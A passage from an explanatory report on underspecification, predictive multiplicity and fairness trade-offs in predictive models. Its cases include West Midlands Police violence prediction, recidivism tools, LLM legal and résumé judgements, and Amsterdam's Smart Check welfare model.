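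According to West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project because the team had not explained well enough how the model would improve on current decisions or why its accuracy was sufficient. The team also had not set out in detail what the police would do with the people on the list, or how they would avoid coercive or unequal treatment of young people. The committee had raised these concerns before. It advised that the project should stop "as the project stands", so the advice applied to this proposal and did not rule out predicting violence.

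The committee had no power to stop the project. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, describe its role as purely advisory, with the Chief Constable or the elected Police and Crime Commissioner responsible for the decision. Oswald chairs the committee. The National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2021) states that by June 2021 the model was on hold "due to the inclusion of predictive analytics". That reason is broader than the one the committee had given, since it would apply even to a precise model.

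The team had meanwhile begun a separate project on violent crime that made no predictions. The National Data Analytics Solution describes a dashboard for the project that uses existing records to sort people into three groups. The "High Harm" group is the top 10% of people involved in violent crime, ranked by how serious and how recent their offences were. The "Connected" group is people whom police have not suspected of violent crime, but who have been suspects or offenders in some other crime and have a direct link to someone recently involved in violence.

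The dashboard does not require the team to choose an outcome to predict. However, one of its purposes is to sort people into groups suitable for intervention, and choosing someone for an intervention to prevent violence still involves a guess about what that person will do. A predictive model at least makes that guess explicit, so someone can count how often it is wrong. To test the dashboard in the same way, the team would have to choose an outcome and follow the people in each group, and they would again have to ask whether a charge is a good record of violence.

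The force also continued with forecasts. West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) records that in December 2020 the committee advised approving, with major amendments, two models that predict violent crime and knife crime over four weeks in squares of about one kilometre. These models forecast crime by place rather than by individual, but they still depend on which crimes the police record. Setchi and colleagues report that West Midlands Police has also been testing a model that predicts which individuals will move from low-level to more serious offending. The model had passed several rounds of review by an independent ethics committee, but the force was not yet using it in operations.

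## When equally accurate models disagree about the same person

Even when everyone agrees on what a model should predict, the data may not settle its prediction for a particular person. Developers who train several models on the same data often get almost the same accuracy from each, yet the models make opposite predictions about some people. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer one model over another. Language models have a related problem when their written instructions leave out something important. Many results then fit the instructions, and the model may produce a different one each time. Both problems are forms of underspecification, but the first has to be fixed with more data or an extra requirement on the model, and the second by having someone complete the instructions.

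### Changing only the random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for underspecification by training the same network several times on the same data, changing only the seed. They checked that the resulting models scored about equally on ordinary test cases, then stress-tested them under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out, such as images from a new type of camera.

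A wide spread of scores in the stress test, whatever their average, is the sign of underspecification. If the training data lead every model to the same shortcut, as the COVID-19 collections did, all the copies should fail in much the same way. If some copies do well and others badly, a good solution fit the training data, but so did worse ones.

One experiment used ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The AUC varied more between copies on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) probably does not explain the difference. Two copies were similarly calibrated for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly for the new one. Across ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall. This evidence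 is weaker because only one skin type showed more variation than chance would easily produce.

The researchers also trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three designs, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The records covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals usually run the relevant blood test in the morning, but they run extra tests at other times on patients who need closer monitoring, so the time of a test partly reveals what staff already suspect. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed unrelated blood tests, the networks' scores fell and varied more. In two networks that differed only in their seed, these changes moved many of each network's predictions across the decision threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

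None of this makes kidney injury unpredictable. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so developers could remove that dependence without losing accuracy, but only because someone had thought to test for it. Comparisons between models also need more care than they usually get. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates that variation between seeds increases the evidence a team needs to claim that its medical imaging model beats another.

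### Counting the people affected

The models that perform almost as well as the best one form the Rashomon set. The name comes from a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Let h₀ be the most accurate model of some type, R(h) the share of people about whom model h is wrong, and ε a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon set is then:

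S = {h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, propose two measures of how much the models in this set conflict. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model reverses. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if developers replaced h₀ with a single competitor. For n people, where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

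ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity counts a person if any competitor's prediction for them differs from h₀'s, and it can be a different competitor for each person. Discrepancy counts the differing predictions of a single competitor, the one with the most, so it can never exceed ambiguity.

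Suppose models A and B are each wrong about 300 of 1,000 people, and 200 of these errors are the same.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose models A and B each make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people, and each is wrong about 300, including 200 they both get wrong. When both are wrong about someone, they have made the same prediction, so they disagree only about the 100 people A alone gets wrong and the 100 B alone gets wrong. Each model is right about half of these 200 people, which is no better than a coin toss, whereas both are right about 75% of the other 800. If a model C is also wrong about 300 people, it might disagree with A about 200, including 100 about whom B also disagrees with A. With A as the baseline, the discrepancy (the largest share of people about whom any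 one model disagrees with A) would still be 20%, but the ambiguity (the share about whom at least one model disagrees with A) would be 30%.

The error rate alone does not determine how often two models disagree. A and B could disagree about anywhere from 0 people, if they shared all their errors, to 600, if they shared none. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε, so this limit is higher when a weak signal leads to more errors.

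They measured the conflict in eight US datasets on re-arrest and failure to appear in court, including the Florida records that journalists had used to study COMPAS. In the Florida data, the best linear model for re-arrest made wrong predictions for 33% of defendants. Among linear models at most one percentage point less accurate, the discrepancy was 17%, meaning that switching to one of them could change up to 17% of the predictions. The ambiguity was 44%, meaning that 44% of defendants would get a different prediction from at least one of them. Ambiguity across the eight datasets ranged from 4% to 53%. In the Florida data on violent re-arrest, ambiguity was 73% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants.

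Ambiguity counts a person if even one competing model disagrees with h₀ about them, even when thousands of others agree. But a casual search can badly understate it. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with standard software instead of searching the whole set, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% in the same Florida data. A team that trains a few models and sees little conflict therefore can't conclude that little exists. The results also depend on how "almost as good" is defined. For models that output a risk instead of a yes or no, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that both measures change considerably depending on whether competitors must match the best model's AUC, calibration or average loss.

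### How often two models agree

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe the worst case. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the typical case instead. They draw many random samples from the training data, train a model on each, and calculate the chance that two of the models agree about a given person. They call this the self-consistency of the prediction. If B₁ of B models predict yes and B₀ predict no:

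self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 when the vote is unanimous and about 0.5 when it splits 51 to 50. In the Florida data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. Whether a model labelled these people as future reoffenders depended on which sample the researchers happened to draw.

Cooper and colleagues propose making no prediction when self-consistency falls below a chosen level. At their level of 0.75, at least 87 of 101 models have to agree, and almost half of the Florida defendants would get no prediction. In a widely used census dataset, this rule lowered the error rate from 17% to 8% among people who still received a prediction. About 40% of predictions for the others would have been wrong. Averaging groups of models before checking their agreement left fewer people without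 a prediction, but 14% of the predictions made were wrong. High self-consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since models can agree and all be wrong.

Equally accurate models can agree about most people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, even though the weights they gave to the inputs varied widely. Most of the people they disagreed on had scores near the threshold.

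Accuracy alone would not have guaranteed so much agreement. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. Let μ be K times the average error rate, and δ the part of μ after the decimal point. Singh and Castillo prove that:

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

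For models A and B, K is 2 and μ is 0.6, so the guaranteed agreement is 40%, which matches the worst case of 600 disagreements. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the rules the search started from, the guaranteed agreement is only 54%. The real rules agreed much more than this because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

The Catalan and Florida results are less far apart than 91% agreement and 44% ambiguity suggest. The 44% is more comparable to the roughly 30% of Catalan prisoners for whom at least one rule gave a different result, and that figure comes from a sample of 78 rules, not a full search. Singh and Castillo also required every rule to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, and they suggest that such requirements may have reduced the disagreement. If so, developers can shrink the Rashomon set by adding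 requirements that a model must meet.

### Personality scores and file formats

A single model can also score the same person differently when an irrelevant detail changes. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, that score job applicants' personalities from résumés or social media profiles. The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects, submitted their details in different forms, and checked whether each tool still ranked the students in the same order. A common standard in psychological testing is a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, between repeated measurements for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

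| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |

Each range covers the traits that the tool scores. For two students, Crystal's score for "steadiness" was about twice as high with a PDF as with plain text, and for two others it was about half as high. Once Humantic AI had processed a résumé containing both an email address and a LinkedIn address, it gave the same personality to any later résumé with that email address, however different the rest of the text was.

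The file-format comparison is more damning than the LinkedIn comparisons because only the latter have these other possible explanations. A LinkedIn profile can contain different information from a résumé, although the sellers treated the two as interchangeable. About four months passed between the tests with and without the LinkedIn address, so a change in the software could have contributed to the difference.

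Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. That is a good reason to reject the two products, but a seller could fix the file-format problem by converting every résumé to plain text. The repaired tool might still be useless for hiring, since even software that scored applicants by the number of letters in their surnames would pass every test of stability.

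### Instructions that leave the result open

A language model may lack information because the request leaves it out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LHAW* with agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by using software. They started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete, then removed details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. For example, an instruction to find a company's top customers might no longer specify whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.

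The researchers did not rely on anyone's opinion of whether the shortened instruction was ambiguous. They ran agents on it several times and sorted it by what happened:

| Category | Result of the trials |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No trial succeeds |
| Divergent | Some trials succeed, and the trials end in different states |
| Benign | Every trial succeeds and ends in the same state |

They also discarded instructions that had turned into a different but complete task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everybody has done what it was asked.

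The final collection has 285 shortened instructions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose this mix, so it does not show how often real instructions have such gaps. In one group of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the shortened versions, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its trials on these tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of them and never asked on a set of programming tasks. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be more harmful than deleting it, because agents often made a confident guess instead of noticing the gap.

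These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at detecting missing information. But no model can reliably guess a preference that the user has not stated and the context does not reveal. The remedy is to ask the user, which worked in these tests partly because the simulated user had the original instruction and so knew the answer. A manager who asks for "the best applicants" may not have an answer.

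### Legal and hiring questions

Many legal standards leave room for judgement. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three language models on 500 US federal appeals in which one of three judges dissented. A separate model summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, presenting both sides equally strongly. Each of the three was asked 20 times per question which side should win, with settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 chose each side at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

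A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and each model sometimes decided that it did and sometimes that it didn't. That case seems to reflect a gap in the legal standard, but most of the instability was specific to individual models. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, about twice as many as chance would produce. Claude 3.5, the most stable model, matched the courts no more often than GPT-4o (53% of the time versus 54%).

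The models in that study date from 2024, and the questions were unusually hard. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a range of newer models on the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. It also reports unstable answers, which changed between versions of a question that kept the literal content as constant as possible.

More recently, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found similar results in hiring. It tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using six ways of asking for a judgement. When a model had to choose between two résumés, the order in which it received them significantly altered its choice. Changing names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did, so an employer could avoid some of the instability by asking for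 a separate score for each résumé.

Even when each résumé is scored separately, results can vary with its wording and with the model used. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) scores each résumé on its own, then rewords it without changing the competence it describes and counts how often the higher-scoring candidate changes. The paper notes that such a change is not always an error, because it can correct a wrong decision. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found only limited agreement between several OpenAI models judging the same résumés, with GPT-5.1 giving higher scores than GPT-5.2.

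In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models were worse at picking the better-qualified candidate when the two résumés were similar. The choice between two nearly equal candidates still matters to them, even if the employer may not mind much which one gets an interview.

### What disagreement justifies

Disagreement usually justifies a repair. If predictions vary because the training sample is small, more cases or an average over many models will make them more stable. Averaging is less helpful when the models fail under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a carefully chosen model may then do better than an average that includes bad ones. More photographs from the old cameras would not show a network how to handle a new one either. Averaging can also hide doubt. A court that asked a language model 20 times and followed the majority would turn a vote of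 11 to 9 into a single confident answer. If the instruction is unclear, someone should rewrite it. If predictions are unstable for only some people, developers can leave those cases to a human.

Disagreement counts against automation when it remains after these repairs and each person is owed a reason for the decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court. Suppose a parole board refuses to release a prisoner because a model predicts reoffending, but an equally accurate model predicts the opposite. The board can explain how its model reached its prediction, but not why that model should decide the prisoner's future. Marx and colleagues therefore list abandoning deployment as a possible response to severe multiplicity. The argument is weak where nobody is owed a reason.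 For example, a city that cannot inspect every restaurant this month could reasonably draw lots to choose which ones to inspect.

A defender of the model can reply that human decision-makers also disagree, and that a fixed scoring rule at least gives the same answer to everyone with the same inputs. Judges had split on all 500 appeals, although the researchers chose the cases for that reason. But when judges split, both sides publish their reasons, and a litigant can use the dissent to argue for a different result. The evidence about recruiters is thinner, because *AutoScreen-FW* assumes that they judge the same résumé inconsistently and imitates them with several language models, rather than measuring how inconsistent real recruiters are. A fair comparison would give people the same files twice, some weeks apart, and count how often they reversed their decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme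 did not ask any judge the same question 20 times. If people reversed themselves more often than the model, returning the task to them would make the decisions more arbitrary.

Multiplicity can also be useful, because it lets developers choose a fairer model without giving up accuracy. Singh and Castillo searched for rules within one percentage point of the best score that had smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On the newest releases, the largest gap was about 5 points, compared with 15 for the RisCanvi model in use. The search may account for only part of this improvement, since the rules it started from already had a gap of about 6 points on those releases. Developers can also still have many models to choose from after considering fairness. In the Florida data, Marx and colleagues found 102 competing models that were nearly the best on both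 accuracy and a measure of fairness.

Singh and Castillo propose to resolve the remaining doubt in the prisoner's favour by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules produces. On the newest releases, this policy was 71% accurate, compared with 65% for a single rule from the start of the search. It wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, down from 43%, but missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%. Accuracy rose mainly because the policy flags fewer people and most prisoners do not reoffend. A high-risk rating under this policy is also easier to justify to the prisoner than one from a single model, because all 78 rules agree on it.

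This works for punishment, where the law already gives people the benefit of the doubt and one prisoner's low score does not disadvantage another, but not for a job or a hospital bed. If two equally accurate models rank two applicants for one vacancy in opposite orders, the employer cannot favour both and needs a further reason to prefer one, which the records do not contain.

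## When building the model means settling a dispute about values

An employer can break a tie between two applicants by deciding what matters most in the job, but records of past applicants don't contain that decision. Building a model requires similar decisions about the target, the threshold, how bad each kind of error is, and which groups the model must treat alike. People who agree on every fact in the data can still disagree about these choices, and a developer who makes them settles the dispute for everyone the model scores.

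Amsterdam's Smart Check model is a good case because the city documented its choices and gave journalists the code. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this screening. It wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the journalists' tests of the model, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the people who built and opposed it.

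Smart Check was a transparent model called an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up one curve per input, much like the later pneumonia model. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The final version left out gender, nationality and age. Anyone with the model could see how each input affected a score, but the curves could not show whether 0.56 was the right threshold or whether mistakes were spread fairly across different groups.

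### The target, the threshold and the groups

The target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city took its labels from about 3,400 past investigations. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct the paperwork, so someone had to decide how serious an error must be to count. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Far fewer applications would have met a target limited to fraud. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates that advised the city, put fraud at about 3% of applications.

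The threshold contains a judgement about the cost of each error. Suppose that missing an investigation-worthy application does harm M, and investigating someone needlessly does harm W. Flagging a person with risk r is worthwhile if r × M is greater than (1 − r) × W. At the threshold t the two are equal, so:

W / M = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.56 gives a ratio of 1.27, which means counting a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed case. No dataset contains W or M. A flag did not decide an application. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the employees who would check the flag, investigate and make the final decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments could be late. The city argued that missed errors hurt applicants too, because people who receive too much may have to pay it back. It projected that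 the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Two people could accept all of this and still choose different thresholds because they weigh the harms differently.

The ratio of 1.27 also assumes that a score of 0.56 means a 56% risk, which was probably far from true. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% is the real base rate, exactly half of the training cases were positive, and the two populations differ in no other way, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real risk of about 9%. A city that flags people at 9% is treating a missed case as ten times worse than a needless investigation, whereas the 0.56 threshold seems to treat the needless investigation as worse. The 7% is only what caseworkers flagged, so the true base rate could be quite different. Still, a council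 that voted for 0.56 because it thought needless investigations were worse could easily have got a policy that treated missed cases as worse.

The choice of which groups to compare is just as open. The city focused on nationality, and later told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, so someone has to decide which groups matter most. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 groups, and the roughly 1,600 applications in the city's later pilot would average only 50 per group.

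### Four ways to count mistakes

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version of the model on Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who were not investigation-worthy (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

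The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures and on Dutch applicants by the fourth. Each measure matches a reasonable complaint. Non-Dutch applicants with flawless applications could object that they had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants with flawless applications. Flagged Dutch applicants could reply that the city had weaker grounds for suspecting them, since 40% of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of flags on non-Dutch applicants.

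The city chose the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second because it focused too narrowly on efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives some of the reasoning. The people a model wrongly flags deserve the most attention when it leads to something unpleasant, such as a fraud investigation, but when the model hands out help, the priority is the people it wrongly passes over. The handbook acknowledges that no definition of a fair model is universally accepted.

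The city's measure is also easier to calculate. An official needs only the size of each group and the results of investigating the flagged people. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications, and cities rarely investigate people they don't suspect.

### Why the measures conflict

The measures are tied together by the base rate. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and a model with precision P and recall R. There are pN investigation-worthy people, and the model correctly flags R × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − P)/P wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore R × pN × (1 − P)/P. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who were not investigation-worthy gives the false positive rate:

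false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P × R

Lighthouse Reports does not give the base rates or recall for Amsterdam, but both can be calculated from the table. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.68% of the group, which was 43.88% of the people who were not investigation-worthy. Those people therefore made up 40.3% of the group, so the base rate was 59.7%. The model correctly flagged 35.36% of the group (53.04% − 17.68%), which gives a recall of 59.2%. The same steps for Dutch applicants give a base rate of 47.0% and a recall of 44.4%.

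| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − P)/P | R | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 43.9% |
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 25.9% |

The products match the reported false positive rates because those rates were used in the calculation, so the match confirms only the arithmetic.

Suppose the model had had the same precision and recall for Dutch applicants as it had for non-Dutch applicants. Its false positive rate for Dutch applicants would have been 0.888 × 0.500 × 0.592, or 26.3%, almost exactly the actual rate. So the gap that looks most like discrimination, a false positive rate of 44% for non-Dutch applicants against 26% for Dutch applicants, is about what the difference in base rates alone would produce.

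Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity to prove that if two groups have different base rates, and the model gets some flags right and some wrong in each group, its precision, recall and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. If precision and recall are equal, the last two factors of the identity are the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) is not, so the false positive rates must differ. The result does not apply to a model that never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses people, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also notes that any two of three common requirements are incompatible when base rates differ: equal flag rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same risk in each group.

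The identity also shows a drawback of the city's chosen measure. The city would have met its goal if the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group. But only 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants were not investigation-worthy, so their false positive rate would have been 34.0%, compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would still have been nearly a third more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

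Much therefore depends on whether the difference in base rates is real. The labels came from caseworkers who chose whom to investigate and then judged what they found. If they were quicker to label a non-Dutch person's application investigation-worthy, part of the 12.7-point difference comes from their judgments, and the model's precision for non-Dutch applicants is lower than it appears. The identity holds whether or not the labels are right, so it can't be used to determine whether the difference is real.

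### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict first became widely known through COMPAS, the court tool that was no more accurate than a rule with two inputs. ProPublica's journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labeled low-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants labeled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

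Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the tool had the same precision and recall for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The rest of the difference comes from the tool's higher recall for Black defendants. A significant imbalance remained when Chouldechova raised the high-risk threshold, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low.

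The argument then turned to which number matters. The case for the false positive rate is that it concerns the people with the most to lose, those a court might detain even though they would not have reoffended. But the rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose 100 defendants in a group would not reoffend and a court detains 40 of them, a rate of 40%. If police start arresting another 100 people who pose no risk, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 20% even though the same 40 people are still in jail. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses a similar argument to show that the rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being. It also points out that making predictions worse for a group can lower that group's rate. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise argues against using equal false positive rates as a test of fairness.

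Northpointe's measure relies on re-arrest records and, like the UK Ministry of Justice's check for ethnic bias, cannot detect bias in the records it uses. Chouldechova adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the same imbalance matters differently depending on whether a high score leads to a harsher penalty or extra help.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out complete equality on every measure, but a model that is unequal on all of them may have room to improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the theorem supports when it claims that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

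The first Smart Check model had such room. If the city had removed the flags from a random one in five of the flagged non-Dutch applicants, the gaps between the groups would have changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 | 0.4 |
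| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| Recall | 14.8 | 3.0 |

Four gaps shrink and none grows. No one should run a welfare office this way, because the city would miss another 71 investigation-worthy applications for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and would openly treat people differently by nationality. But one example is enough to refute the "always" claim. Better inputs or labels might also narrow the gaps without these drawbacks.

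Some trade-offs are still real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%, and a score that means the same risk in both. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, precision is similar (73% and 69%), but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 makes both the false positive rates and recall almost equal across the groups. But by the identity, precision in the second group falls to about 54%. Two people with the same 40% risk would also be treated differently because they belong to different groups.

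How much this matters depends on how equal the measures have to be. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and precision that are arithmetically possible when a gap of up to five points is acceptable. They found many when the base rates differ by less than 20 points, and Amsterdam's differed by about 13. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) describes a method of adjusting a model's outputs that improves three kinds of fairness at once with little loss of performance.

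These results are encouraging but don't guarantee that a city can build such a model. Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for lists of people that would satisfy all the requirements, but they used the known outcomes to do it. A suitable list can exist even if no model could find it in advance. Low base rates made the search harder. For one Ukrainian school exam, where the outcome occurred for 4% of female students and 11% of male students, no list worked, even though the gap was small. Smart Check's training data had base rates near 50%, where compromise is easiest, but the city meant to use the model on all applicants, far fewer of whom were likely to be investigation-worthy.

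### Reweighting the data

When the city tried the first model on recent applications, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected for investigation as people with a Western one. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if this continued, so it reweighted the training data. It gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and did the reverse for cases that were not investigation-worthy.

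The weights make the base rates more equal in the data the model learns from. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 59.7% and 47.0%, like the non-Dutch and Dutch applicants. In the first group, investigation-worthy people get a weight of 0.89 and everyone else gets 1.16. In the second group, the weights are 1.14 and 0.88. This brings both base rates to about 53% without changing any labels.

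Whether the weights correct the data or distort it depends on why the base rates differed. If caseworkers had been unfairly suspicious of people with non-Western nationalities, the weights partly undo that. If the applications really did differ, perhaps because the forms are harder to complete in a second language, the weights train the model on a false pattern to share the burden more evenly. A city might choose to do that, but it would be a policy decision that somebody should be accountable for.

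Reweighting worked on the city's measure, since the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Success on the chosen measure can also be misleading when the labels are suspect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The usual measures showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

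### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The first model had been biased against men and non-Dutch people, and in the pilot the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had also measured its caseworkers' bias, which was against women and Dutch nationals too.

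The reversal may have been partly chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a difference at least that large would arise about 30% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged three times as many people in the same proportions, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Openresearch.amsterdam, which publishes the city's own account, calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

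Accounts of the model's performance conflict too. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In the city's account, the model apparently did better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, which a fair comparison would need. Investigations probably increased because the training data contained so many positive cases that the model scored ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this.

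In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The following April the council agreed not to extend it or develop the model further.

Poor performance was probably not the reason for the decision, since the city's own evaluation was favourable and the obvious fault was easy to repair. The objections of the people affected were probably not the reason either, at least not directly. The Participation Council told the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that combing through personal data was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control. The city removed age and some other inputs and continued for more than a year.

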